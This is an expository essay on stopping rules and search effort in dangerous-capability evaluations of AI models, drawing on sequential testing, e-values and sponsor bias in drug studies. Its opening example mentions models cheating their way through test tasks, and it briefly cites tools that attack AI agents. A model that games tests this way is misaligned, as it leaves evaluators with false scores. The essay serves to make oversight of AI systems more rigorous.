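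Each of these choices is easy to defend, but together they bias the score. For example, a model might be able to solve 20 of 100 tasks, but fail five of those because of faulty tools and cheat its way through five others that it cannot solve. An evaluator who checks nothing will report 20 successes, which is correct only because the errors cancel out. One who checks only the successes will throw out the five cheats and report 15, and one who checks only the failures will restore the five lost successes and report 25. An evaluator who checks both will correct both kinds of error and report 20. If the release gate is set at 18, a careful check of only the successes turns a positive result into a negative one.

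A record of thorough checking is not reassuring by itself. Readers also need to know how many failures the evaluators examined and how they picked them. Evaluators can also protect themselves with blind analysis, in which they decide what to check without knowing which way the result will move.

### Researchers who want to find no difference

Scientists sometimes hope to find no difference between groups. An ecologist who randomly divides animals into a treated group and a control group hopes that the groups don't already differ in, say, body size, because a reviewer could blame the result on that difference. By chance alone, about 5% of such comparisons will have a P-value below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

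Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, examined 1,805 articles from three leading journals in behavioral ecology and found 250 that reported comparisons of this kind. Only four of the 250 reported a significant difference, when chance should have produced 12.5 (P = 0.005). This method favored the ecologists because it counted each article only once, however many tests it contained. The articles contained 510 tests, which should have produced about 25 significant results.

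Most of the unwelcome results are therefore missing, and Chuard and colleagues consider two explanations. In selective reporting, researchers leave an unwelcome test out of the article. In what they call reverse P-hacking, researchers change the data or the analysis, for instance by adding or dropping animals, until the difference is no longer significant. They think selective reporting is more likely because it takes the least work. They also estimate that up to 371 other studies measured such variables without reporting a test, though they call this estimate subjective.

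Chuard and colleagues looked for signs of reverse P-hacking, in which a researcher nudges the data until a difference stops being significant. A researcher who quits at that point should often end up with a P-value just above 0.05, so they expected more values between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. Among the 427 exact values they could use, they found fewer. They still could not rule out reverse P-hacking by the ecologists, because they thought in hindsight that many forms of it would push a value well past 0.10. Many articles also said only that a result was not significant, which kept it out of the count. Their main finding does not depend on whether reverse P-hacking explains it.

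For AI tests, this is good evidence that people who want a null result publish too many of them, but poor evidence about stopping. The ecologists' groups differed only by chance, so a smaller experiment would have produced a significant difference just as often, about 5% of the time. They could not get the result they wanted by running a smaller experiment, whereas an AI evaluator can get it by testing less. The ecologists probably did something closer to hiding runs.

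### Sponsors who want to find no harm

A drug company that pays for a safety study gains if the study finds no harm, and doing less testing makes that result more likely. *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) compared 275 studies funded by the manufacturers of these common asthma drugs with 229 studies that had no drug-company money. Of the company-funded studies, 34.5% found a statistically significant difference in side effects, compared with 65.1% of the others (ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.64).

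Most of this gap came from study design. Company-funded studies more often had features that make side effects harder to detect, and the analysis mentions dose and the use of parallel groups. After adjustment for such features, the ratio rose to 0.94, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.15. Company-funded studies then found significant harm 6% less often, compared with 47% before adjustment, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The lower end of the interval is consistent with a difference of up to 23% from all other causes, including early stopping, missing results and biased analysis.

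The adjustment shows how sponsors may have got fewer findings of harm, but it does not show that they had no influence, because someone chooses the dose before the first patient arrives. A company may have a fair reason to study a low dose, such as that doctors usually prescribe it, but the choice also affects how likely the study is to find harm. The nearest equivalent in an AI test is a small token budget or a poor scaffold, and some developers' reports show signs of such weak elicitation.

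Company funding was also associated with more favorable interpretations of results. Among studies that found a significant increase in side effects, those with company funding were 3.68 times as likely to conclude that the drug was "safe". Anyone who read only those conclusions would have missed the reported harm.

Results for other drugs are less clear. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an organization that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion. They were also 1.37 times as likely to report favorable results on harm, but only four papers had measured this. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored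 studies could be much more likely to report such results, or somewhat less likely.

The reviewers found no sign that sponsored studies were worse on usual standards such as how researchers assigned patients to groups or followed them up. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets the drug. The reviewers concluded that the usual checklist for bias could not explain the sponsors' advantage. This fits with the corticosteroid studies, since a trial can be properly randomized and blinded and still use a dose too low to show harm. A checklist for AI tests could fail in the same way if it covered whether the evaluators followed their procedure but not whether the procedure could have found the capability.

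### What carries over to AI evaluators

The participants were mostly volunteers in short experiments, and the scientists were studying animals and drugs. None of them were testing an AI model. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic is still the most direct testimony on how AI developers feel about such decisions.

A small gain can change when people stop gathering evidence, and this is the laboratory result most likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Chen and Heese assigned the gain at random, so they could show that the motive was the cause, which nobody can do for a real release decision. In their experiment, more evidence was free and a screen showed the correct probability, so participants lacked the ordinary excuses for stopping. AI evaluators must spend money and time before a launch to get more evidence, and no screen shows them the correct probability. They therefore have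 more room for a biased decision and more ways to justify it.

Other differences could make the bias smaller. Evaluators are professionals who work in teams, and a colleague may object when one of them wants to stop. They also know that outside testers or real attackers may later find what they missed. The people in the experiments decided alone, within minutes, with nobody to prove them wrong later. These experiments don't show which set of differences matters more, so their percentages are not estimates of the bias at AI companies.

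The laboratory evidence also covers only part of what evaluators decide. Chen and Heese's participants chose how many balls to draw from a box whose contents they understood, which resembles choosing how many attempts to run with one method, but they could not choose a worse box, as an evaluator might choose a weaker method. The corticosteroid studies are a better guide to the decision to stop looking for better prompts and tools, and in those studies the choice of method mattered far more than any remaining effect that stopping could explain.

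If evaluators are as biased as the people Chen and Heese studied, the timing of a single capability test will seldom be enough to show that its evaluator stopped for gain. After mostly good news, people with money at stake were about 1.15 times as likely to stop as people without, and Chen and Heese needed hundreds of people to detect that difference. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that an evaluator has a financial motive should raise that to only about 53% after seeing the evaluator stop at a reassuring result.

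## Stopping repeated trials without biasing the result

If evaluators tend to stop when the result suits them, a test plan can limit the harm by removing any advantage from stopping early. Statisticians have designed rules for this since the 1940s, mainly for factories and clinical trials. These rules cover repeated attempts with one fixed method, not the search for better methods. To use them, an evaluator must first decide what readers should assume while there is little evidence.

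### Why small tests find nothing

In a conventional test, the researcher presumes that there is no effect and has to collect enough evidence to overturn that presumption. If the evidence falls short, the researcher reports that the result was not significant. A small enough test will miss almost any effect, so "not significant" does not mean "no effect", as Patra and Jha (2026) warn in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice.

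*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other had only the rest of the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The P-value was 0.759, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

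This result does not prove that AI failed to help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

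Hong and colleagues did not stop their trial early. They registered it in advance, kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, and openly stated its weakness. The problem is the presumption that AI gives no uplift unless a trial detects it. Under that presumption, a developer that hopes to report "no significant uplift" does best with an even smaller trial, because it would cost less and be less likely to detect an effect.

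### Presuming that the model can do it

Equivalence testing reverses the presumption. The researcher decides in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then must show that the real effect is smaller. Patra and Jha use the example of a school district that considers a reading app worthless if it raises scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations. To call the gain negligible, the district needs evidence that it is below 0.2. A full equivalence test also checks that the effect is not too far below zero, but for a dangerous capability only the upper limit matters.

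For capability tests, this means reversing the burden of proof and presuming that the capability is present until the evidence rules it out. Suppose the evaluator is testing the claim "the model succeeds in at least 10% of attempts" and accepts a 5% risk of refuting it wrongly. Among models that meet this claim, one that succeeds exactly 10% of the time is the most likely to fail every attempt. It fails 28 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, which is slightly too high. It fails 29 in a row 4.7% of the time, so 29 straight failures refute the claim. Three straight failures are not enough, because a model at 10% produces them 73% of the time.

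The evaluator can also plan a longer test that tolerates a few successes:

| Planned attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 2% success rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |

All three plans are about equally likely to fail a model that should not pass. But an evaluator who wants a negative result and believes the true rate is 2% now gains by testing more. At that rate, with 29 attempts there is a 44% chance that an unlucky success will prevent a negative result, so the evaluator has good reason to choose 61.

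A conflicted evaluator can still gain by choosing a lenient margin. Refuting a 50% success rate takes only five straight failures, while refuting 5% takes 59 and refuting 1% takes 299. The right margin depends on how many times an attacker can try. If failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, a 10% success rate gives someone with ten tries a 65% chance of succeeding, and a 1% rate gives someone with a hundred tries about the same chance. A higher rate may be tolerable where failure would alert the victim or each try takes months in a laboratory. The developer should have to justify the margin before testing starts, since a lenient one can help a conflicted evaluator as much as stopping early.

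### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Under Anthropic's old policy, a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company could show that it was far enough below the capability thresholds. This burden of proof affected a real release in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below it, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not say the same of the next model, Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before.

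Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it activated stronger safeguards because it "could not rule out the need" for them. It continued testing and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later determined that the model was below the threshold. If the model had been presumed below the threshold until shown otherwise, Anthropic would have gained by ending the tests while the answer was unclear. Here the safeguards stayed on while the answer was unclear, so Anthropic needed more evidence to remove them.

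The decision took less work than it might have, because Anthropic had begun preparing the protections after Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether it would need them. The company also relied on its judgment of proxy tasks and testers' reports, without a calculated error rate like the one the 29 failures provide. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protections, which would have been much harder to build. Its policy required that determination for any release under the new standard. The reasons for switching on the lower level of protection don't show how much evidence that determination took, which anyone judging it would want to know.

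### What another look costs

Reversing the burden of proof tempts the evaluator, like the drug researcher, to keep collecting data until the wanted result appears. *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (Sanborn and Hills) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted to gathering more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% admitted to stopping early because they had found the result they wanted.

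Suppose an evaluator plans to reject the claim that a model succeeds at least 10% of the time if it fails all 29 attempts. The model succeeds once, but the evaluator notices that one success in 46 attempts would also be enough to reject the claim, and runs 17 more. If the model succeeds again, the evaluator continues to 61 attempts, where two successes would still be enough. Each test alone has an error rate below 5%. Used in sequence, they wrongly reject the claim for a model with a 10% success rate 4.7% of the time by the first look, 7.2% by the second and 9.0% by the third.

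The second look adds 2.5 percentage points, the chance of exactly one success in the first 29 attempts followed by 17 failures. A fourth look at 76 attempts, with three successes allowed, would bring the total to 10.3%, and a fifth at 89 would bring it to 11.5%.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic figures for this problem in 1969. They covered several kinds of data, including the pass-or-fail kind used here, but the table that later writers reprint is for normally distributed measurements that arrive in equal batches. A researcher who tests after every batch at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, errs this often:

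| Number of looks | Error rate in the 1969 table | Error rate in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 11% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 19% | |
| 50 | 32% | |
| No limit | 100% | |

The error is slightly lower in the worked example, largely because its later batches are smaller than the first, so each look shares more of its data with the previous one. The error still grows in both columns, and a researcher who can keep testing indefinitely can eventually get a result that appears to refute any true claim.

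In the worked example, checking more often does not by itself raise the error rate. An evaluator who checks after every attempt up to the 61st also errs 9.0% of the time, because a model can first pass only at 29 attempts with no successes, 46 with one or 61 with two. The extra error comes entirely from continuing to test after a success. If the threshold is set so that one genuine success ends the test, the evaluator can check after every attempt and the error rate stays at 4.7%.

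### Spreading the error allowance

An evaluator who wants to check the results several times as data come in can set a stricter threshold for each check, so that the total error rate across all checks is 5%. Clinical trials have done this for decades. The statistician Stuart Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every check. With five checks of normally distributed data, a result must lie 2.41 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that falls from about 4.56 at the first of five checks to 2.04 at the last.

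The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which DeMets and Lan (1994) describe in *Interim Analysis*, used the O'Brien–Fleming stopping rule. It gave 3,837 patients either propranolol, a heart drug, or a placebo. An independent board planned to compare deaths in the two groups seven times. At the sixth check the test statistic was 2.82, above the stopping threshold of 2.23, and after long discussion the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings by the calendar, whereas the rule assumed equal amounts of new data between checks. They also asked what would have happened if the board had called an extra meeting.

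Lan and DeMets had answered this with a spending function, which fixes in advance how much of the 5% error rate the researchers may have used up by the time they have collected any given share of the data. They can look at the data whenever they want, and the function sets the significance threshold for each look. DeMets and Lan considered whether someone could abuse this by scheduling extra looks when the results came close to the threshold. In the worst case the error rate can double, but with the usual functions even deliberate abuse raises it no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

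For the 10% claim, an evaluator could use about a third of the allowance at each of three looks. The model passes if it has no successes in 39 attempts, at most one in 53, or at most two in 65. A model with a 10% success rate then passes 1.6% of the time by the first look, 3.3% by the second and just under 5.0% by the third. Compared with the careless version, the first look comes ten attempts later and the last only four later. A model with a 2% success rate passes 87% of the time, and the test takes 50 attempts on average. The fixed plan takes 61 attempts and passes the same model 88% of the time.

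Whether to spend the allowance early or late depends partly on what could go wrong at the start. DeMets and Lan note that the first patients in a trial may not resemble the later ones, which is one reason the heart trial's planners required strong evidence to stop early. The first attempts in a capability test may also involve easier tasks or tools that the engineers are still repairing, so an evaluator who wants to finish quickly should probably need strong evidence to stop early too.

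Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to AI benchmarks in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. They write that users may stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantee, but this holds only if users follow a schedule of looks fixed in advance, which they list as an assumption. They also assume that scores are roughly normally distributed, which fails when successes are rare. After 29 straight failures, the observed variance is zero, so an interval computed from it has zero width and would suggest certainty. For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should use exact probabilities, as in the plan above.

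An evaluator who has seen three successes by the 65th attempt has used up the allowance without refuting the claim. Running another 20 attempts and testing again would raise the error rate above 5%. At that point, the evaluator can honestly report only that the test could not rule out the capability.

### Betting against the capability

Evaluators who don't want to decide in advance when to stop can use e-values. An e-value is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. It can be thought of as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true.

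To test the claim that a model succeeds on at least 10% of attempts, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets before each attempt as though the true rate were 2%. A failure has probability 0.98 at a 2% rate and 0.90 at a 10% rate, so each failure multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089. A success has probability 0.02 at a 2% rate and 0.10 at a 10% rate, so each success multiplies the money by 0.2. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.90 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.10 × 0.2 = 1, so the evaluator gains nothing on average. If the true rate is higher, the evaluator loses money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate is below 10%.

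By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the running total ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, 2026). For *c* = 20, that is 5%. The bound holds however long the evaluator continues and whatever the reason for stopping. The reasoning is similar to that for a fair game. If a player who started with one unit had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, they could stop there and expect to end with more than one unit, which a fair game doesn't allow.

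Reaching 20 takes 36 straight failures, or 55 failures with one success, or 73 failures with two. Each success costs the evaluator about as much as 19 failures earn. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Careless repeated tests | Allowance spread over three looks | E-value of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed with no successes | 29 | 39 | 36 |
| Attempts needed with one success | 46 | 53 | 56 |
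| Attempts needed with two successes | 61 | 65 | 75 |
| Chance that a 10% model has passed by then | 9.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Chance that a 2% model has passed by then | 90% | 87% | 84% |

The e-value test requires more attempts after a success, but the evaluator can keep testing even after a third or fourth success. The total chance of wrongly passing a model with a true rate of 10% stays below 5% however long the test runs. A model with a true rate of 2% will eventually pass, after about 60 attempts on average. Patra and Jha found a similar contrast in a simulated study with 100 looks, where unadjusted testing gave false positives 37.6% of the time and an e-value procedure 2.2%.

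A conflicted evaluator gains nothing by stopping early under this rule, because a total of 12 is not a pass. But the evaluator could cheat by choosing the bet afterwards. With a bet on a success rate of zero, each failure multiplies the money by 1/0.90, so 29 failures are enough to pass, though a single success loses everything. If the evaluator chooses the zero bet when the first 29 attempts all fail, and the 2% bet otherwise, the 10% model passes 6.1% of the time by the 75th attempt. Writing down each bet before its attempt begins prevents this. The evaluator may still split the starting money between two bets or change the bet for later attempts.

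A badly chosen bet can delay a negative result, which hurts the developer, but it doesn't expose the public to a greater risk of a false one. If the model's true rate is 5%, an evaluator who bets on 2% barely gains money on average and may wait a very long time to reach 20, even though the 10% claim is false. The guarantee also requires that every attempt, including pilot runs, count toward the total.

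Ville's inequality also explains the limit on persuasion in the economists' models of stopping. If an audience starts out 60% sure that the capability is absent and must be 95% sure to be persuaded, its odds have to rise from 1.5 to 19, a factor of 12.7. By the inequality, if the model does have the capability, the chance of ever collecting that much evidence of its absence is at most 1/12.7, or 7.9%, which matches the figure from Brocas and Carrillo's formula.

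### The dispute over Bayesian odds

Some statisticians think none of these corrections is necessary. A Bayesian states how likely each hypothesis seems beforehand (the prior), then updates by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. The reason for stopping does not enter the calculation. Rouder defended this view with simulations in *Optional stopping* (2014). He generated data 20,000 times from each of two hypotheses and selected the runs where the odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favor of one of them. That hypothesis had produced 3,072 of these runs and the other 858, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The stated odds still matched the true ones when he let each run continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 or it had 25 observations. In the same simulations, a researcher who stopped at the first P-value below 0.05 had an error rate of 11.5%.

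Sanborn and Hills agree that the odds remain correct in the Bayesian sense, but they ask how often a determined experimenter can get the odds he wants. The chance of reaching *k* to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis is at most 1/*k*, again by Ville's inequality. They point out that this bound requires one of the two hypotheses to be exactly true. In the worked example, the running total is the Bayes factor for a 2% rate against a 10% rate. If the true rate is 5%, neither hypothesis holds, and a patient evaluator is almost certain to reach 20 to 1 in whichever direction the evaluator prefers. If the odds favor 2%, it would be correct to conclude that the rate is below 10%, but wrong to take them as evidence that the rate is 2%.

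de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, went after the priors. Rouder's check draws the true effect from the prior in each simulated experiment, so it works if the prior describes the world. In practice researchers often use a default prior chosen for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald give the example of a standard default for testing a fertilizer, which implies a chance of more than one in twenty that it adds at least six meters to the height of corn. When they fixed the effect at a realistic value and stopped at 10 to 1, the stated odds were on average well above the true ones. They sort priors into four types. With one of them, which suits only certain background quantities such as an unknown variance, stopping does no harm. With another the odds drift when the prior is not quite right, as in the corn example. The other two depend on the design,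 the data or the stopping rule, and for these Rouder's check cannot even be carried out.

Their objection is serious for capability tests. Suppose an evaluator compares a 2% success rate with "the model is capable", represented by a seemingly neutral prior spread evenly over success rates from 10% to 100%. Most models in that range succeed often, so a run of failures counts heavily against them, and the Bayes factor in favor of the 2% rate passes 20 after only nine failures. Yet a model with a 10% success rate fails nine times in a row 39% of the time. The Bayes factor is accurate on average over models drawn evenly from the range, but badly misleading about the model nearest the threshold. Polson and colleagues point out more generally that a Bayes factor is a valid e-value for the average of the prior, and that a guarantee for every model the claim covers is a stronger requirement.

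Rouder would reply that Bayesian odds express beliefs, and that judging them by long-run error rates misses their purpose. He is right about someone who sincerely holds the prior and wants to know what to believe. But the prior in a safety report belongs to a developer who gains from one answer, not to the reader. For a release gate, it makes more sense to require an error bound that holds in the hardest case, when the model is exactly at the threshold. The report can still include Bayesian odds, as long as the evaluator chose the prior in advance and readers can substitute their own.

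### Stopping when the estimate is precise

An evaluator can also stop repeating trials once the estimate is precise enough, whatever it turns out to be. AISI released a tool for this, optstop, in 2026, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes it in detail. The tool tracks a credible interval (97% by default), the range that probably contains the model's true score, for each task and each group of tasks.

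AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a shorter account, explains the tool's two rules for ending a test early. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a width the user has set, or when the interval has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. The tool logs the reason for every stop, and in "shadow mode" it runs the whole test and reports where it would have stopped.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten attempts each. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the average score moved by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was 0.022. AISI acknowledges that the savings would be smaller in a test with fewer planned attempts per task.

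Stopping on precision is a good default for ordinary scores because the evaluator cannot wait for a welcome answer in the same way. But precision depends partly on the answer. A success rate near zero has less random variation than one near 50%, so the interval narrows faster when a model keeps failing. For a single task, with all success rates equally likely beforehand and a required width of five percentage points, a simplified version of the rule would stop after 81 straight failures, while a model that succeeded half the time would need roughly 1,900 attempts. Pilditch found the same tendency, with bigger savings at very low and very high scores.

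This matters because the test may be meant to detect a rare success. Optstop therefore has a guard for estimated success rates below 1%, which treats the interval as five times wider than it is and makes the second rule five times stricter. In the simplified version, a fivefold guard would raise the 81 failures to 416. The nine settings did not trigger the guard, since the weakest model still scored about 5%. Pilditch checked it separately, but the headline savings are not evidence about tests in which a model almost never succeeds.

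Knowing a score precisely is also different from knowing the error rate of a decision based on it. Pilditch's comparison of each shortened test with the full one shows that stopping early hardly changed the score, but not how often a model at a release threshold would wrongly be cleared. For pass-or-fail tasks, optstop also defaults to a prior that depends on the data. De Heide and Grünwald worry about this kind of choice, although their results concern hypothesis tests and optstop estimates scores. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) offers a stricter alternative. It uses the betting method to build intervals that keep their stated reliability throughout the test, so an evaluator can stop at any time. Hsu and Shekhar also tried letting the program choose the most informative questions, but picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

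When a release depends on the answer, the evaluator should stop when an e-value or a planned look refutes a stated claim, and can use a precision rule for the accompanying scores. If the required width were 20 points instead of five, the simplified rule could stop after 18 failures, when a success rate of nearly 20% is still plausible. The interval would then meet its target width without refuting the 10% claim.

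## Deciding how hard to search before calling a capability absent

An evaluator who follows every rule for repeated attempts, or lets optstop decide when to stop them, can still be wrong because a better scaffold would have changed the result, as one did for GPT-4 Turbo. The evaluator therefore also needs a minimum search effort before reporting that a capability is absent.

### Why a short search errs in one direction

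When an evaluator tries different methods and reports the best score so far, stopping early biases the result downward. Trying another method can raise the best score but can't lower it, and, leaving aside luck and cheating, that score can't exceed what the model is able to do. When the evaluator instead repeats one method, the observed success rate may be too high or too low, and more attempts tend to bring it closer to the truth.

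Corrections for repeated looks at the data don't fix a search that ended too early. They guard against stopping on a chance run of failures, but the failures in such a search may all be genuine, because the model can't do the task with any of the methods the evaluator tried.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a formula for how far tests underestimate a model's danger. They place danger on a single scale, assume that tests never raise false alarms, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *r*, the chance that the estimate falls short of the truth by at least *d* levels is e^(−*rd*), and the average shortfall is 1/*r*. If the estimate falls two levels short on average, the evaluator will miss 61% of the models that are one level past a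 threshold. Doubling the sensitivity halves the average shortfall and cuts the misses to 37%. As Bova and colleagues acknowledge, evaluators seldom know how sensitive their tests are, so the formula shows the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

### What five methods or 29 can establish

Suppose that a model has a capability, and that each method the evaluator tries has an independent 10% chance of revealing it. Five methods will all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Twenty-nine methods will all miss it with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. What the evaluator should then believe also depends on the starting point:

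| Independent methods tried without success | Chance of missing a capability that is present | Chance that it is present, starting from 50% | Chance that it is present, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 70% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 58% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

An evaluator who starts from even odds and gives up after five failed methods should still put the chance that the model has the capability above one in three. If earlier models in the same family came close to the threshold, 80% may be a fairer starting point, and the chance is then still 16% after 29 failed methods.

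The arithmetic is the same as for 29 repeated attempts, but there the 10% was the claim the evaluator wanted to refute. Here it is an assumption about how good the evaluator's methods are, and a run of failures can't confirm it. If each method had only a 3% chance of revealing the capability, there would be a 41% chance of all 29 missing it, and their failure would lower the chance that it is present only from 50% to 29%. An evaluator who wants a negative result can get a reassuring number just by being optimistic about the methods.

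### Near-copies and false plateaus

The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent. Suppose the evaluator's 29 methods are five ideas, each reworded several times, and that rewordings of one idea succeed or fail together. The search then misses the capability 59% of the time, as it would with only five methods. If the evaluator tries all five ideas first, the remaining 24 tries can't raise the best score. After 24 tries without improvement, the evaluator will naturally conclude that more searching won't help.

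A false plateau occurs when the score levels off because the evaluator has stopped trying anything new, not because the model has reached its limit. This can happen without anyone intending it. Rewording a prompt takes minutes and building a new scaffold takes days, so a tester under time pressure will tend to do a lot of rewording. A rule such as "stop after ten methods without improvement" doesn't solve the problem. Even if the methods are independent and each has a 10% chance of finding a capability, all ten will miss it about 35% of the time.

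An evaluator who gives one method a larger budget can still underestimate a capability. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares automated systems that try to find and exploit security flaws in AI agents. Quadrupling the token budget of one system, Codex, raised its first-attempt success rate from 38.4% to 45.8%. The rate reached 46.3% when Codex had the same cap per task as AgentXploit, a system that divides the work between an analyzing agent and an exploiting agent. An evaluator who had tested only Codex could reasonably have reported a ceiling of about 46%, but AgentXploit scored 59.3%.

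Evaluators should set a minimum search effort by the number of different kinds of method they try, not the number of variations. Rewording a prompt, giving the model new tools, splitting the work among several copies and training the model further count as four kinds, while two prompts that both ask the model to plan before acting count as one.

### How large a token budget

Researchers have measured computing budgets better than any other part of the search. In 2026 AISI ran models on its narrow cyber tasks, which are short hacking puzzles, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped at a few million tokens would have recorded those tasks as failures.

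The effect is larger when AISI expresses the results as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If the threshold for release had been eight hours, the choice of budget alone would have determined the result.

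As the token budget shrinks, models fail the hardest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Its simulated network The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The thresholds that matter most concern long, difficult attacks, so a tight budget is most likely to turn those results negative. The problem is growing because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

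Cost is a weak excuse for a small token budget, at least for short tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,500, a trivial amount for a company deciding whether to release a model. But the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

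Evaluators could keep raising the token budget until the score levels off, an idea AISI is working on as "minimum informative budgets". In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical study behind some of AISI's results, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call growth weak if the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. For 71 hacking puzzles with five attempts each, at most one of the 355 runs may succeed in the second half of its budget. All ten models they tested, released between April 2025 and April 2026, were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

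This test is a sensible minimum, but it relies on an average. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should also check whether larger budgets still let the model solve tasks it had never solved before, because one new kind of successful attack may matter more than a higher score on tasks it could already solve.

Irregular proposed a different guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway, and the evaluator can choose the budget at the lowest point. This works well for tasks the model sometimes solves. If the model has never succeeded, the cost per success is infinite at every budget, so the measure gives no guidance when the evaluator is about to report a negative result.

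### When extra tokens stop helping

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, which grades models' answers to realistic health questions against doctors' criteria, McFadyen and colleagues found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak.

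McFadyen and colleagues then split the same total budget into ten separate attempts instead of one long one. The chance of at least one passing answer rose from 50% to 78%. The long runs had levelled off because the models kept giving essentially the same answer, and a program ended each run once it detected the repetition. Fewer than one run in a hundred used up its tokens. The plateau was therefore real for a single long attempt, but the models could do better with the same budget.

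An evaluator should count the best of ten separate attempts only if the attacker could pick it out. A hacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, but a novice with ten different suggestions for fixing a failed biology experiment may not know which to believe and may lack the resources to try them all.

Researchers have also been wrong about where a plateau would come. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr describes how the team expected early models' scores on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to flatten as the models made more attempts. The team even thought it saw a slight bend between 12 and 20 attempts, but when it collected more data, the scores kept rising. No release depended on this result. An evaluator who expected and wanted the same bend could easily have stopped at 20.

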